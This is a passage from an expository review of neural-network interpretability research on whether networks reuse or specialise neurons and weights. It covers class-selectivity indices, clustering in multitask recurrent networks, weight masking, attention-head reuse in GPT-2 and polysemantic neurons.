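| | | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | no change |
| | | about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| | | 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

Increasing selectivity was much more harmful. In ResNet18, even the smallest increase tested lowered accuracy significantly, and the strongest pressure towards selectivity reported left accuracy at about 25%. The researchers ruled out two simple explanations: that many neurons had stopped responding altogether, and that neurons responded to very few pictures.

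One possible reason is that a neuron with an index of 1 is active for only one class, so pushing every neuron towards 1 discourages features that several classes share. This would fit the hypothesis about reuse. Alternatively, the added term might have made training harder, although equally strong pressure in the other direction did not have this effect.

In the networks with low selectivity, a neuron could have lowered its index without becoming less informative. If a neuron averages 1 on cats and 0 on everything else, its index is 1. Adding 9 to all its activations reduces the index to (10 − 9)/(10 + 9) ≈ 0.05, but the neuron still distinguishes cats from other classes just as well. Leavitt and Morcos also measured how many of the pictures that most excite a neuron come from a single class. This measure, which adding a constant can't change, also fell, so the neurons did become less selective.

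A network could also move its selectivity from individual neurons into mixtures of them. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective mixtures and found that these also became less selective overall, but barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. Bau and colleagues found the most object detectors in the late layers of VGG-16, so the networks may have kept much of their information about classes in their own late layers and spread it over several neurons.

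### Class selectivity and general features

The results conflict less than they seem to. Morcos et al. and Zhou et al. agree that removing one selective neuron barely changes overall accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos found that networks can learn to work with little class selectivity, but an ordinary network could still rely on the selective neurons it has.

None of this directly tests the hypothesis about general features, because a detector that many classes share should have low class selectivity. Suppose a neuron is fully on for $k$ of $K$ classes and off for the rest. Its average is 1 on its best class and $(k-1)/(K-1)$ on the others, so

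$$SI = \frac{K-k}{K+k-2}.$$

With ten classes, a neuron that is on for one class has an index of 1, while a fur detector that is on for all six animal classes has an index of only 0.29. Keeping only the most selective neurons would discard shared detectors, just as the correlation threshold did. The index also depends on the number of classes. A fur detector that is on for 100 of 1,000 classes has an index of 0.82, so a high value doesn't mean that a neuron responds to just one class.

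Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation made neurons less selective for class but increased the information their activations carried about the class. Such neurons could detect features that several classes share, or they could mix unrelated features. Since batch normalisation also reduced the number of concepts that neurons matched in AlexNet, mixing probably explains at least part of the change.

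### Interpreting the removal of one neuron

If removing a neuron does no damage, others may have taken its place. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some neurons mattered to most classes, others to particular classes and others to none, and that several neurons could represent the same feature. Leavitt and Morcos describe an experiment by Amjad and colleagues in which such redundancy may have affected the conclusion. Removing neurons one at a time again suggested that selectivity was unimportant, but removing more and more of them together suggested that it was useful. The section on Llama-3.1-8B describes a direct measurement of redundancy in a language model.

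Some training methods, such as dropout, encourage redundancy. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any one neuron did much less damage to the worst-affected class. The layer also had far fewer interpretable neurons, so dropout may have spread information across combinations of neurons as well as duplicating it.

If removing a neuron causes damage, some of it may come from the value that replaces its activation. A neuron whose activation is always between 5 and 6 never outputs 0 in normal use, so a 0 may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to what the neuron detects. Replacing the activation with its average isn't always safer. In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero.

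A likely reason is that many neurons are off for most pictures. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on one picture in ten and 0 on the rest. Setting it to 0 changes nothing for nine pictures in ten. Setting it to its average of 1 changes its output on every picture, and 1 is a value it never takes. A researcher could instead use the neuron's activation on another randomly chosen picture, which is always a value it does take, but this could still produce the unnatural combinations of activations described earlier.

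Removing random neurons is a useful comparison, because unnatural values should cause damage in that case too. But a random neuron may already be off on pictures of ski resorts, in which case setting it to zero changes nothing. A fairer comparison would use neurons that are as active on those pictures as the snow and mountain neurons.

Finally, a drop in accuracy on one class doesn't show which feature the network has lost. The neuron that responds to beds might also respond to curtains, and bedrooms often have both. A researcher could divide the photographs of bedrooms and youth hostels by whether a bed is visible. If the network uses the neuron to detect beds in both classes, removing it should reduce accuracy on the photographs with beds in each class and have little effect on those without.

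## Groups of units in a recurrent network trained on many tasks

Researchers can choose what artificial tasks have in common, whereas nobody can list in advance every feature that bedrooms and youth hostels share. For example, they can design two tasks that both require a network to remember a direction, then check whether it uses the same neurons to do so in both.

Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one network on 20 tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) then studied how such networks carry out the steps that tasks have in common. Both groups used recurrent networks, in which the neurons' activations at one moment feed back into the same neurons at the next, so the network can hold on to information after the input has gone.

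### Twenty tasks in one network

The tasks are simplified versions of experiments that neuroscientists run on animals. The network receives directions on a circle in two modalities, which we can think of as motion and colour, and it has to respond with a direction. One input tells it when to wait, and 20 others tell it which task to perform. The tasks include:

- *Go:* respond in the direction of the stimulus. In a delayed version, the stimulus disappears and the network has to remember it.
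- *Anti:* respond in the opposite direction.
- *Decision:* respond in the direction of the stronger of two stimuli. In some versions, a delay separates them.
- *Decision with context:* do the same when the stimuli have both motion and colour, but ignore one of the two.
- *Matching:* respond only if two successive stimuli match, or only if they don't.

Yang and colleagues mixed the tasks at random during training, and a network with 256 recurrent neurons learned all of them. To find out which neurons worked on which tasks, they calculated each neuron's task variance:

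$$TV_i(A) = \Big\langle \big(r_i(j,t)-\bar{r}_i(t)\big)^2 \Big\rangle_{j,t}.$$

Here $r_i(j,t)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at time $t$ when the network performs task $A$ with stimulus $j$, and $\bar{r}_i(t)$ is its average over all stimuli at that time. The angle brackets indicate an average over stimuli and times. A neuron that outputs 5 throughout a task for every stimulus is active but carries no information about the stimulus, so its task variance is 0.

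Task variance can group neurons that a co-activation graph would separate. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 for left and 0 for right, and another does the opposite. Their correlation is −1, so a graph that keeps only positive correlations would not connect them. But both have a task variance of 0.25, and if they respond this way in the same tasks, their task variance profiles will be the same.

Yang and colleagues divided each neuron's task variances by the largest of them, then clustered neurons with similar profiles. They chose the number of clusters that best separated the neurons, which was about 15. Some clusters matched components that several tasks share. One was selective in the Anti tasks, and another in decision tasks both with and without a delay. In a similar analysis of the stages within each task, they found a cluster that was selective during the response but not during the stimulus.

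### Removing the clusters

Yang and colleagues then switched off each cluster and tested the network on all 20 tasks. They got their clearest results by looking more closely at the two decision tasks with context. Some neurons were selective almost only when the network had to use modality 1, others almost only when it had to use modality 2, and a third group was about equally selective in both tasks.

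Removing the modality 1 group left the network unable to perform the task that required it to use modality 1 and ignore modality 2. Removing the modality 2 group had the same effect on the task with the modalities reversed. Removing the shared group impaired every decision task. The effect depended on which group was removed, which general damage can't explain, so this is good evidence that the groups have distinct functions.

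The shared group is also good evidence of reuse, because several tasks that require a decision depend on it. Without the modality 1 group, however, the network could still make decisions in a task that showed only modality 1. The shared group receives input from both modalities directly, so the network seems to need the modality 1 group only when it has to ignore the other modality. The modality 1 group is specialised, but the network doesn't use it every time it processes modality 1.

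The connections fit this account. The modality 1 and modality 2 groups inhibit each other and excite the shared group. The input that signals the network to use modality 2 also strongly inhibits the modality 1 group.

Yang and colleagues also tested for reuse by combining task inputs. The delayed Anti task adds a memory requirement to Anti, just as delayed Go does to Go, so they switched on the inputs for Anti and delayed Go and set the input for Go to −1. The network performed delayed Anti well, although the input for that task was off. The same arithmetic failed for the matching tasks, so the network had learned only some of the relationships between tasks.

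### Clusters and the activation function

Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings to see when clusters form. The number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest that their method allowed, and it depended mainly on the activation function, the simple function that each neuron applies to its sum:

| Activation function | Range of outputs | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
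| ReLU, or a smooth version called softplus | 0 upwards, with no limit | more than 80% of networks had over five clusters |
| tanh, or tanh with negative values set to 0 | −1 to 1, or 0 to 1 | about 80% of networks had only two clusters |

Yang and colleagues suggested that clusters tend to form when activations have no upper limit, but could not explain why. Driscoll and colleagues instead found that neurons specialised when the activation function could not be negative, and did not specialise in networks with ordinary tanh. The two studies therefore disagree about tanh with negative values set to 0, which has an upper limit but cannot be negative. In Yang and colleagues' study, no standard recurrent network with either form of tanh learned all 20 tasks, so their tanh results come only from a more complex design in which gates control how quickly each neuron changes.

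Driscoll and colleagues also found that the ordinary tanh networks grouped the tasks much as the other networks did. But each group corresponded to a set of directions (patterns of activation spread over many neurons) rather than a set of individual neurons. A co-activation graph of such a network might show no clear communities even if the network reused the same computation in many tasks.

### A memory that two tasks share

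Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable piece of computation a dynamical motif. They simplified the inputs, which left 15 tasks, and studied how the network's state changes over time. The state is the list of all the neurons' activations at one moment, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. When the inputs are constant, some states are fixed points, where the network stays once it arrives. A dynamical motif is the pattern of movement around a set of fixed points that carries out one of these reusable computations.

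The clearest example is a memory for directions. In a task called MemoryPro, the network sees a direction, waits after it disappears, and then responds in the same direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. A network trained on both tasks works as follows:

1. While the stimulus is visible, the task input steers the state to a different place for each task. A stimulus at 90° leads towards a response at 90° in MemoryPro and at 270° in MemoryAnti.
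2. When the stimulus disappears, the state moves to a ring of fixed points. Each point on the ring stands for one response direction, and the state stays near the point where it arrives. This is the memory.
3. During the wait, the ring lies in directions that the output neurons ignore. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates so that the outputs can read it.

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether the two tasks share one ring or have two similar rings by blending the two task inputs in small steps and locating the fixed points at each step. The ring persisted at every step and changed smoothly, so they count it as one motif. The method can miss sharing, because two motifs that seem separate along one path of blended inputs might connect along another. It also relies on blends that the network never received in training.

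Networks nearly ten times larger, with no noise, still shared motifs, so the sharing was not a result of having too few neurons. It did not come from the inputs alone either, because trained networks with different designs grouped the task stages more like one another than like untrained networks.

### Lesions and a new task

In the 15-task network, Driscoll and colleagues clustered neurons by their variance in each stage of each task, then removed individual clusters. Removing one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the network's state still moved to nearly the same place while the stimulus was visible, but the ring barely rotated when it was time to respond. Removing another cluster disrupted MemoryAnti and left the fixed points in MemoryPro almost unchanged.

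These results link a group of neurons to a step in the computation, which a drop in accuracy alone can't do. But the paper illustrates six selected removals. For two of them, Driscoll and colleagues combined neighbouring clusters because the boundary between clusters is somewhat arbitrary. Removing random groups of the same size would show how unusual such selective damage is.

The strongest test of reuse involved a new task. Driscoll and colleagues first trained networks on other tasks, then froze everything except the weights from the new task's input. In a network with 256 neurons, that leaves 256 weights to train, while the 65,536 weights between the neurons stay fixed. They used MemoryAnti as the new task and varied the earlier training:

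| Earlier training | Learning MemoryAnti |
|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | fast |
| MemoryPro, and an Anti task in which the stimulus stays visible | about as fast |
| MemoryPro, and a Pro task in which the stimulus stays visible | slow and variable |
| None | slow, or no learning |

Two tasks were therefore enough for fast learning, provided that one supplied the memory and the other the reversal of direction. The networks in the third row had also learned two tasks but did not learn fast, so the number of tasks alone does not explain the speed.

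Csordás and colleagues raised the problem that a new task can use old neurons through different connections. Freezing the weights makes this harder but doesn't guarantee reuse, because a new input can push a network into states it never visited before. This happened in networks without earlier Anti training, which reused the old memory but developed a new fixed point for the reversal. When the earlier training included both the memory and the reversal, blending the inputs confirmed that the new task shared fixed points with the old ones.

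Two matching tasks did not benefit. They had stages unlike those in the other tasks, and networks that could train only the new input never learned them as well as networks that could train all their weights.

### When separate neurons use less energy

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) propose that a network might give two variables separate neurons because doing so saves energy if activations can't be negative. They measure energy as the average squared activation.

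Suppose the variables $x$ and $y$ are independent and range from −1 to 1 with an average of 0. A neuron that represents only $x$ can output $x + 1$, where the baseline of 1 keeps the activation from going below zero. A neuron that mixes $x$ and $y$ might output $0.8x - 0.6y + b$. The lowest value of $0.8x - 0.6y$ is −1.4, when $x$ = −1 and $y$ = 1, so $b$ has to be 1.4. If $x$ and $y$ have the same variance, both neurons vary equally, but the mixed neuron uses more energy because of its higher baseline.

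Whittington and colleagues prove that under these constraints, in the linear code with the lowest penalty on activations and weights, each neuron represents at most one independent variable. They also published a second theorem, for networks that receive only mixtures of the variables, but it was wrong without further assumptions, which a corrected version adds. In experiments, networks separated the variables only when activations could not be negative and training also penalised large activations and weights. Encouraging neurons to be mostly inactive did not have the same effect. When the inputs were non-linear functions of the variables, only the later layers separated them.

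Variables in real data are rarely independent, but encoding them in separate neurons can still use the least energy. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that it does when the extreme values of the variables occur in every combination, even if some combinations are rare. The exact condition is less strict. The data only need to spread far enough towards the extreme combinations, and how far depends on the correlations.

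We can check this by comparing two codes that carry the same information. One has the neurons $x + b$ and $y + b$, and the other has $(x+y)/\sqrt{2} + b$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2} + b$. In each case $b$ is the lowest baseline that keeps the activation from being negative:

| Combinations of (x, y) in the data | Energy, separate | Energy, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), equally often | 4 | 6 |
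| The same four, but x and y are equal 80% of the time | 4 | 6 |
| (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1), equally often | 3 | 2 |

The second row is the case of the fur and grass photographs. The correlation is 0.6, but the 20% of exceptions make separate neurons more efficient. In the third row, $x$ and $y$ have a correlation of 0, but they are never extreme at the same time, so the mixed neurons can have a lower baseline, about 0.7 instead of 1. We therefore can't tell from the correlation between two features whether a network will mix them.

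The third row also shows that whether a code is "mixed" depends on which variables we treat as features. In those data, $x+y$ and $x-y$ are each either −1 or 1, and all four combinations occur. Someone who treated the sum and the difference as the features would say the second code has one neuron for each.

Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea in non-linear networks. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and was trained to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. With penalties on activations and weights, the hidden neurons separated these two variables. Removing extreme combinations of the variables from the training data made the neurons mix the two, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Without the penalties, the neurons did not separate the variables even when region and position were independent.

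The idea may also explain two conflicting experiments on grid cells, neurons in the brain that represent an animal's location. In one experiment, the cells also responded to rewards, while in the other they represented only location. The first experiment placed rewards in fixed positions, so some combinations of location and reward never occurred, while the second placed them randomly during some periods. In Dorrell and colleagues' simulations, neurons represented location and reward separately until every room had fixed rewards.

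Neurons can also look mixed because a researcher has overlooked a variable. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal that keeps track of three objects whose positions are correlated, and each neuron represented only one object. But a researcher who knew about only two of the objects would think that neurons for the third responded to both. The same could happen in an image classifier if a neuron detects a feature that nobody has labelled.

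This theory fits the ordinary tanh networks well. A neuron whose activity can be negative needs no baseline, so a mixed code incurs no larger penalty than a separate one. The theory doesn't fit all of Yang and colleagues' results, because the strength of the penalties on activations and weights had much less effect on the number of clusters than the activation function did. The proofs also apply to the best possible linear network, not necessarily to the one training produces. Dorrell and colleagues' theorem requires more neurons than variables, so it doesn't cover superposition.

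### When mixing is useful

Another explanation from neuroscientists for neurons that respond to several variables is that the mixing itself is useful. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term "mixed selectivity" in 2013 for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that encode combinations of variables during complex tasks. The advantage comes from non-linear mixing, in which the response to a combination is not just the sum of the responses to its parts.

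Suppose an animal has to turn right if exactly one of two cues is on, and left otherwise. Neurons $a$ and $b$ each detect one cue. A later neuron can't make this decision by comparing a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ with a threshold, because if the sum is below the threshold with both cues off and above it with either cue alone, it is higher still with both on. Adding a third neuron $c$ that is on only when both cues are on makes the decision possible, because $a + b - 2c$ is 1 when exactly one cue is on and 0 otherwise. A third neuron that only added $a$ and $b$ would not help, because the later neuron would still be comparing a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ with a threshold.

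*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports neurons of this kind in animals that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to find a reward. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that such codes also make information more reliable, even when no task requires the combination. But these codes may not be widespread. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found only limited non-linear mixing in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, with more in the prefrontal.

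Mixed selectivity is evidence against the idea that each neuron detects one feature, but not necessarily against reuse. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* found that the same patterns of brain activity represented information in several tasks. A brain or network could reuse such a pattern even if every neuron in it also took part in other patterns.

How a network learns also affects how much its neurons mix tasks. Yang and colleagues trained some networks on one task after another while protecting the weights most important to earlier tasks. In these networks, the two context-dependent decision tasks shared many more neurons than in networks trained one task at a time without this protection. Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys performing similar tasks looked more like the protected networks. Networks may therefore develop separate groups when they can reorganise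 old connections for new tasks, and reuse more of their existing neurons when they have to preserve those connections.

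## Finding the connections that a function uses

The recurrent networks in the previous section shared neurons between tasks, but that doesn't mean the tasks used the same connections. Csordás and colleagues therefore looked for the individual weights that a function needs.

### Learning a mask

Their method starts from a trained network:

1. Freeze all the weights, so that nothing the network has learned can change.
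2. Choose a function and collect examples that need only that function.
3. Give each weight a switch that either keeps it or sets it to zero. The full set of switches is the mask.
4. Train the mask to give correct answers while keeping as few weights as possible.
5. Keep every weight whose switch is more likely to be on than off.

For weight $i$, training adjusts a number $l_i$, and the probability of keeping the weight is $1/(1+e^{-l_i})$. This probability starts at 0.9. The mask's loss is

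$$\text{loss on the chosen function} + \alpha\sum_i l_i,$$

so a higher $\alpha$ removes more weights. Csordás and colleagues raise $\alpha$ until a mask for the whole task starts to lose accuracy, then lower it slightly. Each switch has only two positions because a mask that could rescale weights might change the function that the network computes.

They compare two masks by their overlap (the intersection over union of the weights they keep). Because the expected overlap is often unclear, they also invert masks, removing the weights a mask keeps and keeping the rest. If a function has weights of its own, inverting its mask should destroy that function and leave the others intact.

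### One adder or two

The main test of reuse is the example from the first section, in which a network has to output both a + b and c + d. The numbers have two digits, and the network outputs only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair has its own input and output neurons, so the network could share an adder only in its hidden layers. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, so the two sums could not interfere with each other. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, could also compute the sums one after the other. Before masking, both networks got essentially every sum right.

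| Network | Weights kept | a + b correct | c + d correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| | all except that mask | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| | all except that mask | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. The masks for the two sums overlapped little, and Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned addition separately for each sum instead of reusing it.

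They tested specialisation with networks that either added or multiplied two numbers, using the same input and output neurons for both operations. When it kept only the weights in the addition mask, the feedforward network added correctly every time, and tended to add even when told to multiply. The masks shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. But the networks specialised only partly. Removing the addition weights lowered accuracy on multiplication to 69%, and removing the multiplication weights lowered accuracy on addition to 20%. In the LSTM, removing either set left accuracy on both operations at 6% or less.

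In the two experiments, sharing depended more on whether functions had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same function. This may be because reuse requires routing. To use one adder twice, the network has to deliver c and d to it in the same form as a and b, then send the result to a different place. An ordinary network has to do this routing with the same kind of weights that transform the data, which Csordás and colleagues suggest is hard to learn.

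Spare capacity also affects how much a network reuses its weights. The researchers trained one network on a series of digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different way. A new first layer could undo each shuffle, so the later layers could stay the same. Yet each task shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier ones until the network began to run out of free weights. When they set each new mask to start out favouring weights that earlier tasks had used, sharing in the later layers rose substantially.

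Driscoll and colleagues found that even much larger recurrent networks shared motifs across tasks. The tasks used the same stimulus inputs and response outputs, which should favour sharing on Csordás and colleagues' account.

### Could the masks miss a shared adder?

To check that their method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the hidden layers received no information about which pair was in use. The hidden-layer masks then overlapped almost completely.

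Inverting the mask for a + b could also break that sum simply by disconnecting the inputs a and b. A control experiment therefore inverted the mask only in the hidden layers and kept the input and output connections that a mask for the whole task had selected. In the feedforward network, accuracy was 7% on a + b and 62% on c + d, so the hidden weights mattered too.

When they restored every input and output connection, however, the network was around 90% accurate on both sums, although the hidden weights selected for a + b were still missing. They infer that the network contains several subnetworks that can each solve the problem.

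This weakens the evidence against reuse. Suppose the hidden layers contain two adders, each able to add either pair. The mask for a + b might keep one adder while the mask for c + d keeps the other. The masks wouldn't overlap, even though the network could use the same adders for both pairs.

Training two masks for the same sum would test whether low overlap is evidence of separate adders. If these masks overlapped as little as masks for different sums, it would not be. Csordás and colleagues report a similar check for an image classifier, in which repeated masks for the same two classes overlapped by 93% on average. The check matters more for the addition network, where they found signs of redundancy.

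### Image classes and new combinations

For CIFAR-10 classifiers, Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on all ten classes and then ten more, each with one class left out. They kept the output layer's mask the same, so any difference came from earlier layers. In a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40% to 60%, with little change for the others. In a 110-layer network, it fell by close to 100% for some classes. When they left out airplanes, the network classified airplane images as birds or ships, perhaps because all three often appear against a blue background.

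The result suggests that each class depends on some weights that the others don't need, but it probably overstates how many. If no training picture shows an airplane, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so removing weights that favour that answer can improve the mask's score. Those weights might include some that other classes also use. Scoring the mask only on the nine remaining outputs would remove this effect.

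The language experiments used SCAN, a dataset in which the network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". Networks often fail on combinations that were missing from their training data. Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of command, then trained masks on restricted sets. In one of these sets, "jump" appeared only on its own, while other actions appeared in combinations.

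The restricted set was still enough to work out every rule. If the network applied one "twice" rule to all actions, the mask should have kept it, and "jump twice" should still have worked. Instead, accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply, apparently because the network had learned weights for particular combinations. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights for "JUMP".

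They found a similar drop on five kinds of mathematics problem when they trained masks on easy examples and tested them on hard ones. This is weaker evidence, because even a general method may need extra weights for larger numbers or longer expressions.

### Looking for the steps of a task

These masks isolate parts of a dataset, not a step such as "repeat the action". Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for such steps directly in *Break It Down*. Their networks were given four images and had to pick the one that broke a rule. Under one rule, a shape had to be inside another shape and touching it. Other rules involved the number of shapes. In a language version, the sentence to pick contained an agreement error, such as a singular subject with a plural verb.

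They trained two kinds of convolutional network on the images and a small version of BERT on the sentences. After freezing the weights, they trained a mask for one step, such as detecting "inside", on examples where contact made no difference. If the network has a separate part for each step, two things should happen:

- The selected weights alone should do better on examples that depend on "inside" than on examples that depend on "contact".
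- The network without those weights should do better on "contact" than on "inside".

The researchers tested 16 combinations of network, task and step. For the selected weights alone, the difference was statistically significant in all 16. With those weights removed, it was significant in only eight: five of the 12 image cases and three of the four language cases.

In the ResNet50 networks trained on number and contact, removing the contact weights had the predicted effect, but removing the number weights did not. Lepori and colleagues suggest that contact has a small module while number is more spread out. The mask sizes don't fit this explanation well. In two of the three networks, the contact masks kept 31% to 42% of the eligible weights, while the number masks kept less than 3%.

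Starting from a BERT model already trained on general text made the division between steps more consistent. Pretraining gave no clear benefit for images, but the ResNet50 was pretrained only on the experiment's own images, so this may not reflect a difference between vision and language.

The results extend the evidence for specialisation to more complex tasks without contradicting the finding about reuse. "Inside" appeared in two of the image rules, but a separate network learned each rule, so no network had to use its "inside" detector in two contexts.

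### Masks on random networks

Choosing which weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training. Suppose a neuron receives the same signal through four random weights: 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.7. Keeping only the first two gives a total weight of 0.5, while keeping only the last two gives −0.6. With millions of weights to choose from, a mask may produce a function that the network never learned.

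Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated their procedure on networks with random weights. Using masks, they again found subnetworks that did better on the target step than on the other, so this result alone isn't evidence that training produced a module.

After removal, however, the random image networks performed at chance on both steps, and the random BERT networks often did better on the step whose weights had been removed, the opposite of the prediction. By this comparison, the trained networks differed from random ones in seven of ten cases, including all four language cases.

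This control tests whether the method produces the pattern by itself. It doesn't test whether the selected weights are special within the trained network, since a random image network can't do the task even before any weights are removed. A better test of that would be to remove equally many random weights from the same layers of the trained network, similar to Hod and colleagues' comparison for groups of neurons.

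The trained networks also had an advantage. For each one, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 mask settings and chose the one with the largest difference after removal, measured on separate validation examples. They reused these settings for the random networks instead of running a new search. The results therefore reflect the clearest division the search found, rather than a typical one.

### Subnetworks that the whole network does not use

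Even in a trained network, a mask can reveal an ability that the whole network doesn't show. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a transformer to translate English sentences into Japanese. In training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects. They then tested it on sentences in which such phrases described indirect objects.

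The whole network translated 47.0% of these sentences correctly. Training a mask on other sentences of the new kind produced a subnetwork that translated 91.4% correctly. For phrases that described the subject, the whole network scored 0.0% and the subnetwork averaged 57.0%, with large differences between runs.

The weights for better translations were present, but the rest of the network must have interfered with them, or the mask must have combined them in a new way. In either case, the subnetwork's accuracy doesn't describe what the whole network normally does. Csordás and colleagues reduced this risk by training masks only on tasks the network had already mastered. In several networks, they also masked only half the layers. The masked layers usually still worked with the unmasked ones, which suggests that the masks hadn't changed the calculation much.

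Several different masks may also work equally well. Lepori and colleagues trained three masks for each step in one ResNet50. The three "inside" masks overlapped by at least 96% in every layer, but the three "number" masks overlapped by only 13% to 52%. The network may therefore use a weight for number even if a single "number" mask leaves it out.

The overlap between "inside" and "number" was mostly 3% to 12%, which Lepori and colleagues take as further evidence of modules. But the masks kept about 27% and 15% of the available weights, and two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 11%. The researchers also compared only the weights common to all three masks for each step, and these smaller sets would overlap even less by chance. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the network actively keeps the steps apart.

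### Attention heads shared between language tasks

The best evidence of reuse in a language model comes from larger units than single weights. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. They compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium:

- *Names:* after a sentence about Matthew and Robert, complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew".
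- *Colours:* after a list of three coloured objects, give the colour of one of them.

"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compares the attention heads a model uses to complete a sentence with the right name and to give the colour of an object. The method replaces a head's activation with its activation on a different prompt and traces the effect on later heads and on the answer. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and "mover heads" later copy the answer. Between these steps, "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in the name task, while other heads point them towards the object in the question in the colour task.

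Of the 32 heads that were important for at least one task, 25 were important for both. GPT2-Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about two. The overlap was much lower with two other tasks. The circuits for names or colours contained 17% to 22% of the components for comparing years and 25% of those for naming capital cities.

Merullo and colleagues then intervened on the colours task, which the model got right only 49.6% of the time. They forced three inhibition heads and one other head to attend to the wrong colours, as these heads would attend to the wrong name in the names task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. Some improvement was likely, because the intervention supplied information about which colours were wrong. But changing the inhibition heads also made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names task, and this is more informative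 than the rise in accuracy. The connection between these heads therefore works in both tasks, although the model doesn't use it effectively for colours without the intervention.

Larger models shared fewer of their important heads between the two tasks. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT2-Large and none were the same in GPT2-XL. Some of GPT2-XL's heads could still do the same job in both tasks, but the model relied most on different heads for each. This resembles the addition networks, which had enough capacity to learn the same function more than once.

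Two tasks that share a head may still use different connections, because each head contains hundreds of thousands of weights. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a more direct test, which runs the circuit found for one task on the other and measures how well it reproduces the whole model's behaviour.

Which step the tasks share also matters. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that symbolic and ordinary-language versions of a task used some of the same heads. But both versions required a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might only have helped to produce that answer. The paper warns against assuming that heads will or won't be reused in a new setting.

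### Encouraging specialised connections

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, tested whether a penalty on large weights encourages specialisation. Their network calculated a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same inputs, with separate outputs for each. They silenced one weight at a time, rather than learning a mask, and kept the quarter of the weights that mattered most to each calculation.

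They also scored how concentrated each weight's importance was on one calculation. With an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights towards zero, the median score in the deepest hidden layer rose from 0.277 to 0.883. The first layer remained much less specialised. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that the layout of inputs and outputs strongly affects sharing, because the deepest layer is closest to the separate outputs.

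Shi and colleagues also report connecting the extracted parts in new ways, without retraining, to reproduce a calculation the network had learned. This suggests that the parts are reusable, but not that the original network reused them.

Masks and single-weight tests can still miss specialisation that doesn't line up with individual weights or neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) removed groups of directions in a layer instead. In language models, this separated syntax from meaning even though the two used overlapping sets of neurons.

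## The neuron that responds to cats and cars

When two functions use overlapping sets of neurons, as syntax and meaning did in Saha and colleagues' language models, the shared neurons might mix unrelated features, or they might detect something general that both functions need. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, responds to cats and to cars, and researchers have interpreted it in both ways.

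*Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, made the neuron famous. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of the debate, quotes their description of a neuron that responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Olah and colleagues concluded that these have nothing in common. The images they generated to excite the neuron showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shared pattern.

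They called such neurons polysemantic, a word that describes a neuron's responses without explaining them. Other researchers had also seen such neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces discussion of possible causes back to the early 1980s. It also reports that Geva and colleagues found about 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

On this reading, 4e:55 is evidence against the hypothesis that neurons specialise into reusable feature detectors. Later layers might use its output for both cats and cars, but they would not be reusing a single feature.

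### Why overlapping features can pay

Two years later, Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation for such neurons. Overlapping features cause errors mainly when they occur together. Few photographs show both a cat's face and the front of a car, so these features could share neurons with few errors.

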